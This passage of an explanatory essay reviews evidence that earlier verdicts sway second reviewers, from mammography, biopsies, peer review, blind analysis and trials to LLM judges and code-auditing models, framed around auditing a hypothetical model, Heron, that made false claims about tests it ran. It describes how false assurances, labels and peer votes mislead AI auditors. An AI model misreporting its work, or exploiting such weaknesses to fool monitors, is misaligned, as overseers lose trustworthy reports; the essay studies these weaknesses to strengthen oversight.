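Dutch and English readers also seem to differ in how they respond to a first reader's all-clear. A Dutch second reader could change the outcome only for a woman whom the first reader had cleared. The extra recalls under blinding therefore suggest that unblinded readers had been deferring to all-clears, unless the first readers themselves recalled more women in blinded months. The English readers showed no such deference. Dutch readers may have hesitated to recall a woman on their own because doing so sent her straight to hospital, whereas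 in England it only sent her images to an arbiter. Neither study tested this explanation, so the screening evidence does not settle how far a false all-clear misleads a second reader, which matters most when the audited system might be dangerous.

### When the second reader can choose to look

In Scotland, second readers start out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. De Vries, Staff and colleagues analysed 83,265 sets of mammograms from one Scottish service in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023). Second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves, and less often with less experienced ones. For some pairs of readers, the rate of agreement also depended on who read first, which a shared style of reading cannot explain.

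Deference to status would fit the European firearms study, in which knowing the first examiner's conclusion mattered more when that examiner had higher standing. But the Scottish data did not record which second readers had looked at the first result, so the evidence for deference is indirect. Pairs of readers that agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration, though they did not find measurably fewer cancers. With only 712 cancers across 81 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

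De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers might learn from seeing a senior colleague's opinion, but warn that this reduces independent evaluation. Letting auditors choose whether to see earlier verdicts has the same drawback, since the least confident auditors may be the most likely both to look and to defer.

### A triage note that mentions heart failure

Screening readers all look at the same images, but auditors also decide what to test, as emergency doctors do. When a patient with heart failure arrives short of breath, the cause may be the heart failure or a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse records a short reason for the visit.

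*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 such visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had been diagnosed with heart failure, but the nurse's note mentioned it in only 4.1% of visits. The researchers adjusted for clinical differences and compared visits to the same doctor.

| Outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
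|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row is the main reason to suspect bias. If the note had identified patients who were less likely to have a clot, fewer of them should have turned out to have one within 30 days. Instead the rates were about the same, which suggests that doctors tested less without good reason and found some clots later than they could have.

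The small number of clots makes this less certain. The notes mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits, and before adjustment only about two of those patients had a clot diagnosed in the emergency department. The 30-day comparison is also compatible with a modest difference in real risk. Some patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was getting worse, in which case the patient, not the note, influenced the doctor. Ly and colleagues could not rule this out, and they did not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

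One suggestion is to give doctors a patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. For Heron, that would mean telling the outside team about the false claims but leaving out the "minor issues" heading.

### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Pathologists who give a second opinion on a biopsy often know the first one. A randomised trial led by Joann Elmore, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), tested whether knowing it changes their diagnoses. 149 pathologists who specialise in skin each classified 18 biopsies of moles and melanomas on a five-step scale from benign to invasive cancer, without seeing anyone else's opinion.

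At least a year after their first diagnoses, the pathologists received the same slides again without knowing they had seen them before, according to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*. For a random selection of cases, the researchers also showed them another pathologist's real diagnosis, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own earlier one.

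The participants were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their diagnosis after seeing a more severe one as after seeing none, and 1.38 times as likely to lower it after seeing a milder one. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that the same happened when their original diagnosis had been correct, with ratios of 1.96 and 1.37. Before the trial, 31% had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, but their diagnoses shifted too, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them and the rest.

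This is strong evidence that a colleague's verdict can sway an expert, and the random selection rules out most other explanations. But it doesn't show that knowing the verdict makes second opinions worse overall. The diagnosis shown always differed from the participant's own, so it was wrong whenever the participant had been right. In ordinary practice, the first pathologist is often right and can save the second from a mistake.

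Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, tested pathologists' accuracy on 100 biopsies against a reference diagnosis agreed on by a panel of three experts. A single pathologist was right 65.3% of the time. They also combined the opinions of three pathologists by taking the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed. The combined diagnosis was right 69.2% of the time when the three worked separately and 69.9% when they saw the earlier opinions.

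Blinding therefore made no detectable difference to accuracy, which is the best evidence in medicine against a general rule of shielding. The comparison was not randomised, because the blinded and unblinded opinions came largely from two different studies. A difference of two or three percentage points could also have gone undetected. But there was no sign of the large loss of accuracy that the trial by Elmore's team might suggest.

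Blinding reduced unanimous agreement among the three pathologists from 59.8% of sets to 49.9%. When the combined diagnosis was wrong, they were unanimous 19.0% of the time with blinding and 29.9% without. Treating disagreement as a warning would therefore have flagged about 81% of the wrong diagnoses with blinding and 70% without. Blinding would also have led to more unnecessary warnings, since blinded pathologists disagreed more often even when the combined diagnosis was right.

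Unblinded pathologists, who knew the first two diagnoses when they gave the third, were also more confident when they agreed with both, even if all three were wrong. One case was an invasive melanoma, which belonged in the most severe of the five classes. In two of its 16 unblinded sets of opinions, all three pathologists agreed on a diagnosis two classes too mild, and a patient would have had little reason to ask for a fourth opinion.

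Kerr and colleagues suggest an initial blinded review, followed by a discussion if the pathologists disagree. This might require little change. Most of the specialists in their study said that, in ordinary practice, they look at the slides, then read the first opinion, and then settle on a diagnosis. They would only need to write down their own diagnosis before reading their colleague's.

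## Does hiding earlier judgments help in science?

Pathologists or auditors who are asked to write down their own view first might then cling to it. Peer reviewers are in this position when they score a paper, read the author's reply and decide whether to change the score. At NeurIPS 2016, a large AI conference, reviewers changed the score in only 9.8% of reviews after the authors replied. Anchoring to their first scores could explain this, but so could weak replies.

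### Do reviewers cling to their own first scores?

In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues used a deception to separate these explanations. They asked 108 researchers, mostly doctoral students in computer science, to review the same invented paper during a video call. Half saw its main result as an animated graph, in which the new method raised ratings from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the ratings reached only 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their scores.

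The reviewers who first saw the frozen graph gave the paper an average score of 5.5 out of 10, then raised it to 5.9 after seeing the animation. Those who saw the animation from the start gave it 6.0. Reviewers also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions. The frozen-graph group's rating rose from 1.9 to 2.4, the same as the other group's rating. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring.

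The null result is more convincing for the question about evidence than for the overall score. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a random reviewer from the animation group would outscore a random one from the frozen-graph group, counting ties as half. With no anchoring, the figure after revision should be 50%. For the overall score it was 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 61%. But it was only 59% before revision, so the interval doesn't rule out that reviewers ignored the correction completely. For the question about evidence, the figure fell from 64% to 49%, with an interval from 38% to 59%. That makes complete anchoring unlikely, though the study could have missed partial anchoring. Liu and colleagues also departed from their preregistered plan, which was to compare only the average overall scores. That difference was just 0.13 points, so the change probably did not hide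 an effect.

These reviewers could change their minds without embarrassment, because the fault lay with a web page. An auditor who has told a company's board that a model is safe would have to admit a mistake to change that verdict. The experiment is therefore somewhat reassuring about private first judgments, but less so about public ones.

### Telling reviewers about a rejection

Telling reviewers about another committee's verdict had a clearer effect. Some computer science conferences ask authors to declare whether another conference has rejected their paper, and in 2020 one large AI conference, IJCAI, required them to attach the earlier reviews. Organisers hope that this saves reviewers work. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether disclosing a rejection also lowers a paper's scores.

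In one experiment, 133 novice reviewers, mainly master's students and junior doctoral students at leading American universities, each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. About half of them read in a short checklist on the first page that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before. The other reviewers of the same paper saw a checklist without that line. Reviewers who were told of a rejection scored the paper 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They also gave lower marks for quality, clarity and significance, and were no less confident in their reviews.

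Because assignment was random, differences between the papers cannot explain the gap. It is harder to say whether the reviewers overreacted, since no one knows what score each paper deserved. A rejection is only weak evidence against a paper, because leading computer science conferences reject most submissions. The reviewers could also read the paper themselves. A later committee that already knows about the rejection would count it twice, once directly and once through the lower scores.

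The participants had little experience, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn against applying the result to senior reviewers. Good reviews could also earn participants an invitation to review for ICML, another major conference. People who want to impress a committee have a reason not to be more generous than the previous committee was. Junior auditors hoping for further contracts could feel the same pressure.

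Reviewers who have already committed to a view in writing may be harder to sway. Liu and colleagues report that a randomised trial run by ICML's organisers found no evidence of herding in the discussions reviewers hold after submitting their reviews. However, reviewers in a discussion encounter arguments as well as scores. Grant reviewers in two other experiments saw little more than numbers, and many of them changed their scores.

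### Do low scores pull harder than high ones?

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in two real grant competitions at an American medical school, which together awarded more than $250,000. The 369 evaluators were medical school faculty, far more senior than Stelmakh's students. Each scored a proposal independently, and nearly all then saw a range of scores that the experimenters had invented and attributed to other experts. The evaluators could then change their own scores.

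In the first competition, 47% of reviewers changed their scores, according to Stelmakh and colleagues' summary of an earlier publication. Across both competitions, more than 99% of changes were towards the invented scores. A small control group of reviewers saw only their own scores again, and none of them changed their scores.

The table shows the average change compared with evaluators who saw scores in the same range as their own. The scales ran from 1 to 8 in one competition and from 1 to 9 in the other.

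| Evaluations included | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All 723 evaluations with invented scores | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| The 430 with a middling first score | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| The same 430, comparing equal first scores | −0.66 | +0.50 |

Lane and colleagues concluded that criticism influences evaluators more than praise does. The first row shows a large gap in that direction, but the evaluators who saw lower scores are not comparable with those who saw higher ones. Only evaluators who began with middling scores could be shown either. Those who began very high could see only lower or similar scores, and those who began very low could see only higher or similar ones. In the second row the gap almost disappears, and it is small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates. It widens again among evaluators who started from equal scores. The experiments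 are therefore strong evidence that other people's scores influence experts, but weaker evidence that low scores influence them more.

In the second competition, evaluators also explained their decisions. When they had seen lower scores, 85% of their comments dealt with the proposal's merits, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Many of those who had seen lower scores reported further weaknesses. They may have found real flaws on a second look, or looked for reasons to justify a change they already wanted to make. If auditors respond the same way, an earlier "fail" could prompt a more thorough search than an earlier "pass".

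By one standard, the evaluators moved too little. In the first competition, the invented scores were always two to three points away from the evaluator's own, and the average shift across both competitions was less than one point. An evaluator who believed the scores came from several equally competent colleagues should have moved more than halfway towards them. Collins's complaint that people give good advice too little weight could apply here, even though this advice was worthless. The grant-maker would still do better to collect the evaluators' initial scores and average them itself, because scores that have moved towards one another contain less independent information.

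### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Physicists use blind analysis to hide a result from the people calculating it. A computer program adds a secret number, the offset, to every result the analysts see. They can still check whether two halves of their data agree, because the offset shifts both halves equally, but they can't tell whether the result is close to a published value or a theorist's prediction. They decide which data to discard, which corrections to make and how large the uncertainty is before they remove the offset, and they commit to publishing whatever result appears. When a study compares two groups, a colleague can scramble the group labels instead.

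In the 1930s, the American physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Calculating it required knowing an angle in the apparatus, which Dunnington asked the machinist to make close to a certain value without revealing the exact figure. Dunnington measured the angle only after finishing the rest of the analysis. KTeV, a particle physics experiment at Fermilab in the 1990s, used a hidden offset and a secret choice of whether to reverse the sign of the result, so its analysts could not tell whether a correction had raised or lowered the true value.

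Another Fermilab experiment closely resembles a second audit because it repeated a measurement that Brookhaven National Laboratory had published years before, of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Everyone on the team knew Brookhaven's number, so two people outside the team set the experiment's main clock to a secret frequency, which shifted every result by an unknown amount. Each analysis group also had its own software offset, so the groups could not adjust their results to match one another's. When the team revealed the frequency in 2021, its result agreed with Brookhaven's. The analysts could not have produced that agreement by favoring Brookhaven's number, but a flaw in the equipment might still have done so, since Fermilab had reused Brookhaven's magnet.

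Blind analysis does not prevent errors caused by faulty equipment. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The collaboration had kept the final timing corrections out of the analysis until the end, so the analysts had not steered towards this result. The main cause was a badly connected optical cable.

The same technique could help auditors who estimate a number. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models depended on whether it included other developers' models, and METR already knew Anthropic's own figure for its research speed-up. If a colleague had first multiplied the results by a secret factor, the analysts could have chosen which models to include without knowing which choice would bring their estimate closer to Anthropic's figure.

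### Constants that stayed close to earlier values

The usual argument for blind analysis comes from the history of physical constants. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, published in 1913, was about 0.6% too low, roughly three times its stated uncertainty, mainly because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman described how later values rose gradually instead of moving straight to the correct one. He attributed this to physicists looking for a mistake when their number was well above Millikan's and looking less hard when it was close.

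A physicist can bias a result without falsifying anything or making an invalid correction. Suppose a measurement has ten small errors, five that push the result up and five that push it down. A physicist who corrects errors only until the answer looks familiar will leave in place the ones that push it toward the familiar value.

Feynman's story simplifies the history, however. Much of the correction came around 1930 from X-ray measurements of crystals, a method that did not depend on the viscosity of air.

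Measurements of the speed of light followed a similar pattern. Four results published between 1928 and 1941 ranged only from 299,768 to 299,778 kilometres per second, although each had a stated uncertainty of 10 or more. The true value is about 299,792, and Albert Michelson had come closer in 1926 with 299,796. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the evidence into a recommended value of 299,776 with an uncertainty of 4, which was too low by four times that uncertainty. New methods after the Second World War soon gave the right value.

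Physicists now know the right answers, so this history shows that the earlier ones were wrong and that their stated uncertainties were too small, but not that anyone steered towards a published value. Three of the four measurements used the same kind of electrical shutter, so they may have shared a technical fault, which would shift the results in the same direction and make them agree more closely than their stated uncertainties suggest. Physicists may also have left discrepant results unpublished. A proper test would need blinded and unblinded teams measuring the same quantity, and physicists seem to have adopted blind analysis without one. Medicine is the best source of such comparisons.

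### The dispute over clinical trials

In a clinical trial, an outcome assessor decides how each patient has done, for example whether a wound has healed. An unblinded assessor knows which patients received the new treatment and may expect them to do better. This expectation could influence the assessor's judgment much as an earlier verdict could, though the two are not quite the same.

Some trials have both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with usable data on 4,391 patients. They measured the treatment's effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, and divided the unblinded assessors' ratio by the blinded assessors' ratio. A result below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment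 look better. The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

To see what 0.64 means, suppose half of untreated patients have a bad outcome and blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.8. The treatment then lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 50% to 44%. Unblinded assessors with the average bias would report a fall to 34%, almost three times the real benefit.

In a typical trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have removed this bias. Good overall agreement between two auditors therefore doesn't prove that they are unbiased, because a few judgments biased in the same direction can change the conclusion.

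In 16 trials that used rating scales, unblinded assessors also exaggerated the benefit, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). By 2024 researchers had found 66 trials, with either kind of outcome, that allowed a direct comparison of blinded and unblinded assessors. In the 43 that contributed to the main estimate, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 29% (a ratio of 0.71).

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found a very different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. The study, known as MetaBLIND, compared separate blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. For subjective outcomes judged by an observer, the ratio was 1.01, so on average the unblinded trials did not exaggerate treatment effects. MetaBLIND also found no average difference from blinding patients or healthcare staff, though those estimates were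 often less precise.

| Comparison | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of assessor in the same trial | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Same design, with searches up to 2024 | 43 | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) |
| MetaBLIND, all subjective outcomes | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| MetaBLIND, slightly subjective | 155 | 0.94 (0.71 to 1.21) |
| MetaBLIND, moderately subjective | 165 | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.38) |
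| MetaBLIND, highly subjective | 77 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63) |

#### Why the two designs disagree

When a trial uses both kinds of assessor, they judge the same patients, or nearly the same ones, so differences between trials cannot distort the comparison. But few trials use both, and the organisers of those that do may have chosen to because they already suspected bias. Four of the 21 trials had published papers mainly about comparing the assessors. The results of those four did not differ significantly from the rest, which is some reassurance.

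MetaBLIND covers many more trials and more ordinary ones, but its blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways. Trials with blinded assessors were also better at preventing doctors from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get. That difference should make unblinded trials exaggerate benefits more, so it can't easily explain a null result. Other differences could, such as how closely a trial imitates everyday practice, where patients often take their treatment irregularly. Trials that do so may tend to skip blinding and to find smaller benefits, which would hide an exaggeration by unblinded assessors.

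For many trials, Moustgaard and colleagues also had to infer from the publication whether the assessors were blinded, and any errors would tend to push the ratio towards 1. Blinded assessors also sometimes guess the treatment. MetaBLIND included only reviews that combined blinded and unblinded trials, and reviewers may be more willing to combine them when their results look alike.

The two sets of results are closer than their averages suggest. An exaggeration of 8% to 14% would fit both MetaBLIND's interval and the latest interval from trials with both kinds of assessor. The direct comparisons are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, but MetaBLIND is a good reason to doubt that the bias is usually as large as 29% or 36%. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies that compared trials with and without blinding.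 It concluded that trials with unblinded assessors may slightly overestimate treatment effects, but rated the evidence for this as low-certainty.

Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their result and still recommend blinding where feasible. A current guideline for planning trials, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, also describes blinding as a common safeguard, particularly for subjective outcomes. But the guideline generally discourages blinding the committee that monitors a trial's data as they come in. That committee may have to stop a harmful trial, so it needs all the evidence, as a jury or a company's board does.

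### When does hiding matter?

Hiding an expected answer should matter most when the outcome is subjective, because an assessor who counts deaths has little to interpret. The data don't firmly support this. In Hróbjartsson's review, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but that trend could easily be due to chance. MetaBLIND found the opposite trend, which could also be due to chance. Trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors rarely involve objective outcomes, so they provide little evidence on how subjective and objective outcomes differ.

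Even in physics, a precise number can depend on many judgments. A clock reading is objective, but someone decides which readings to discard and when to stop looking for errors. Similarly, red-teamers can count their successful attacks exactly, but the count depends on which attacks they tried and how long they kept going. They can remove some of this discretion by fixing their tests and stopping rule in advance, even if they already know the earlier verdict.

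People also need a reason to favour one side. Unblinded assessors usually favour the new treatment, but in some unusual trials they favoured the older one by a comparable amount, presumably because they expected more from it. The exaggeration was especially large in industry-funded trials, where the ratio was 0.57 (0.37 to 0.88). However, researchers' ratings of how involved assessors were in a trial did not predict how biased the assessors were.

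In the Heron audit, the auditors need only check the logs to see whether the model ran a test it claimed to have run, so knowing about the company's "pass" should hardly affect their answer. The "pass" could influence them much more when they decide whether four false claims amount to deception, or whether to spend another week looking for a fifth. It would probably influence them most if they respected the company's staff and already expected Heron to be safe.

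## Are AI models that work as auditors swayed by earlier verdicts?

In the Heron example, an AI model scored the company's 200 test transcripts, and the outside team might use another model to score them again. Such AI auditors range from LLM judges, which are language models that score text, to agents that run their own tests. They can receive an earlier verdict even if nobody intended it, because software that passes work from one model to the next may leave the last score in the prompt (the text a model is given to work from).

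AI auditors are easier to experiment on than people. The researchers who retested pathologists waited at least a year for them to forget the slides, but a model starts each new session with no memory of the last. Researchers can show it the same text hundreds of times, with and without an earlier verdict.

### Random scores that looked real

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts included summaries, stories and factual answers of decent but unremarkable quality. In the plain version, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules. Another version also described the text as a revised attempt and gave its "prior score", which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark but presented as real. They attempted 192,000 calls and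 got usable scores from 185,271.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores when they saw the random number, though two of the drops were tiny. The drop was 0.67 standard deviations for GPT-4.1 and 0.44 for Claude, close to the average of 0.58 in the courtroom experiments that compared seeing a figure with seeing none. The comparison is rough because a model's scores vary for different reasons than judges' sentences do.

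The presence of an earlier score may matter more than its size. On one story the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.0 with the plain prompt, 4.8 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.4 when it also included an earlier score. The average was almost the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. In ordinary anchoring, a lower number should pull the answer lower. The model may instead have treated any score below 4 as a sign that an earlier judge had rejected the text. If so, the experiment is closer to a test of whether an earlier "fail" sways the model than of whether a number does.

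All the random scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a falsely high score would raise the score a model gives. The note also included the attempt number, which could account for some of the effect.

#### Wrong labels in compliance work

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks whether companies' messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted each case into one of three categories, and their labels served as the correct answers. An older AI classifier had got 222 of the cases wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it re-examined the cases without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong label.

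The classifier had got the other 219 cases right. GPT-4.1 was right about 167 of these on its own. When the researchers then showed it a wrong label for each case, it switched to that label in 17 of the 167 (10.2%).

An audit that corrects half as many errors is a poor audit, but it would have been reasonable for GPT-4.1 to give a good deal of weight to the opinion of the classifier it was checking. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right in 215 of the 441 cases and the classifier in 219. The researchers also never showed GPT-4.1 a correct label, so they measured the harm from wrong labels but not the benefit from right ones.

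Even with the label hidden, GPT-4.1 gave the classifier's wrong answer in 66% of the 222 cases, compared with 82% when it was shown that answer. Most of the shared errors therefore came from weaknesses the two models had in common, or from cases that were hard for both.

### Code marked SAFE or VULNERABLE

Earlier verdicts are more typically labels, such as "pass", than scores. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 435 vulnerable functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) and their repaired versions. Each prompt labeled the code SAFE or VULNERABLE and attributed the label to an automated security analysis. Every function appeared once with each label, so the label carried no information about the code.

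The table shows how the models' answers changed, in percentage points, when the label changed from SAFE to VULNERABLE.

| Model | Vulnerable code flagged | Repaired code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +41 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +28 | +24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 |
| Llama 4 | +9 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9 | −11 |
| Mistral 3 | −9 | −14 |

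For each model, the VULNERABLE label added about as many false alarms as correct detections. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, caught 122 more vulnerable functions with the label but also raised 141 more false alarms. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the label changes how readily a model flags code but hardly changes how well it distinguishes vulnerable code from repaired code.

Collins's defence of people who follow good advice could apply here, since a sensible auditor who trusted the label would behave in much the same way. Shahriar and colleagues reject this kind of defence. They argue that a model would not have raised so many more false alarms if it had used the label as a reason to look harder. They also found that models sometimes flag vulnerable code for the wrong reason. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 passed a vulnerable function until the prompt attributed it to an eminent security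 engineer. It then flagged all nine functions but identified the real flaw in only two.

Their argument shows that the label did not improve the models' search, but it does not show that trusting the label was unreasonable. The criminalist's paradox arises either way for someone who reads both reports.

One weakness of the volume-knob result is that the models did little better than guessing. Half the functions in the set were vulnerable, and so were only 49% to 55% of those the models flagged. Labels could not have made the models much worse at distinguishing vulnerable from repaired code, because they could barely do so to begin with. The prompt also limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning. A stronger auditor might respond to labels differently.

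GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 moved in the opposite direction from the other models. The share of vulnerabilities that GPT-5.2 found was nine percentage points lower with the VULNERABLE label than with no label. So an evaluator can't correct for an earlier verdict by assuming that every model leans towards it.

The wording of a favourable result also mattered. For five of the models, a SAFE label changed the detection rate by an average of 11 points compared with no label, while a statement that the code had "passed" pre-merge security checks changed it by only 4. Unfavourable results changed it by about 8 points with either wording. This supports the idea, raised in the discussion of preliminary injunctions, that a quick check should report only what it tested. "Passed 200 short scenarios" might mislead an AI auditor less than "low risk of deception".

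### False assurances and false alarms

Earlier evaluators usually report specific claims that an auditor can check, not just a bare label. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat such claims when they are false. They ran 16,572 audits on 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, using eleven configurations (models with particular settings).

Their software searched each function for risky operations, such as reading from a list at a position that might not exist. For each operation, it recorded which safety checks the code contained and which were missing. The researchers then wrote two kinds of false note. In a false assurance, they claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check. In one case, they wrote that line 12 ensured that a number was not negative, although line 12 contained no check. In a false alarm, they claimed that a repaired function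 still lacked the check that the repair had added.

Any note, true or false, draws attention to part of the code, so Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations in the same function. A difference in the verdicts would then reflect whether the notes were true. Shahriar and colleagues could not make this comparison because their labels contained no specific claim.

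DeepSeek's standard chat model detected 64% of real vulnerabilities when given false assurances, down from 75%. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances reliably lowered detection for four, by 13 to 19 percentage points, and most for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. After false alarms, the DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions instead of 67%, apparently because the alarm directed it to the right line, where it found the check.

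Accuracy can hide a false note's effect, because a model that already flags nearly everything can't respond much to an alarm. Liu and Gao also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim. Across the seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts 16 points more than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). Liu and Gao wrote down this prediction before running the models but made the document public only afterwards. The main comparisons use at most 83 vulnerable and 67 repaired functions, so the figures for single models are rough.

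#### Why assurances go unchecked

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. It usually looked for a check that a note described as missing, but when a note described the check as present, it often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to other code.

Assurances might also be harder to disprove, because the auditor has to establish that something is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model only to check the claims. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually disprove an assurance when asked to. But it rejected all the false assurances for only 36 of 57 functions, compared with all the false alarms for 48 of 57, so difficulty probably explains part of the gap.

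In the same exercise, the model also rejected 45% of the true warnings. Its resistance to false warnings may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to reject warnings, which would be dangerous in an audit where the warning was true.

The results on labels and on specific claims are compatible. A VULNERABLE label led most of Shahriar's models to raise more false alarms, because they had no particular claim to investigate. A specific alarm gave Liu and Gao's models something to check, and they often found that it was wrong. Of the five layers of information, a label is a verdict, while a claim about line 12 is closer to a finding. A company that removed the word "pass" from Heron's file but left in "all other test claims match the logs" would still give an AI auditor the kind of information that misled these models most.

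The asymmetry can also run the other way. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six older open-weight models judge whether content was harmful. The models then saw the opinions of six invented peers, in lines such as "My current choice is A", and judged again. When the peers disagreed with a model, it switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time. All six models judged "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe on their own but unsafe after the peers called it unsafe.

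These models may have erred on the side of caution because the question was about harmful content, or because the peers gave no reasons the models could check. The two directions also involved different items and different mixes of models, so the 58-point gap can't be attributed to direction alone. A company can't assume that only false assurances are dangerous, and would need to test its own AI auditor with both kinds of error.

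### When a whole panel sees the verdict

Taking a majority vote among several AI auditors protects against individual mistakes, but not against a message that misleads them all. In Hu and Qu's experiment, a majority of the six models flagged 43% of harmless items when the invented peers abstained. When the peers wrongly called the items unsafe, the majority flagged every one. The models' average false-alarm rate rose from 57% to 88%, and at 88% a majority will almost always be wrong even if the models' mistakes are otherwise independent.

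Seeing other models' real verdicts can also remove useful disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven AI judges whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then after each had seen the other six judges' verdicts and brief reasons. For the 291 pieces that Shu could follow throughout, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the exchange, at least one judge had dissented from about two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions. After two more rounds, every wrong decision was unanimous. The pathologists who saw one another's diagnoses showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

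Shu's controls show that most of the rise in unanimity came from asking the judges to look again, not from showing them the other judges' verdicts. Asking them to look again without showing them anything produced 80% of the rise, and showing the verdicts without reasons produced 92%. Without the first control, the verdicts would have seemed to cause nearly all of it. The verdicts did influence which way judges moved, though. When Shu displayed random verdicts instead, about nine in ten changes were towards the displayed majority.

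The 291 pieces were also easier than the rest. Shu started with 600 and dropped any for which a judge gave an unreadable answer, and unreadable answers were far more common when the panel was closely divided.

### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt, but researchers have also tried to make models resist the influence of verdicts they can see.

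| Remedy | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to ignore the earlier score | GPT-4.1, scoring one summary | Score fell by 0.46, against 0.43 without the warning |
| Warning to ignore the earlier label | GPT-4.1, 219 compliance cases | No loss of accuracy, against a loss of 7.8 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4.1, the same summary | Score fell by 0.63 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4.1, the same cases | Accuracy fell by 5.5 points |
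| Separate check of each claim | DeepSeek chat model, false assurances | Detection rose by 12 points |
| Separate check of each claim | Qwen-Plus, false assurances | Detection rose by 6 points, not significant |
| Fresh session | Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing its own work | 28.6% against 27.1%, not significant |

#### Warnings and more reasoning

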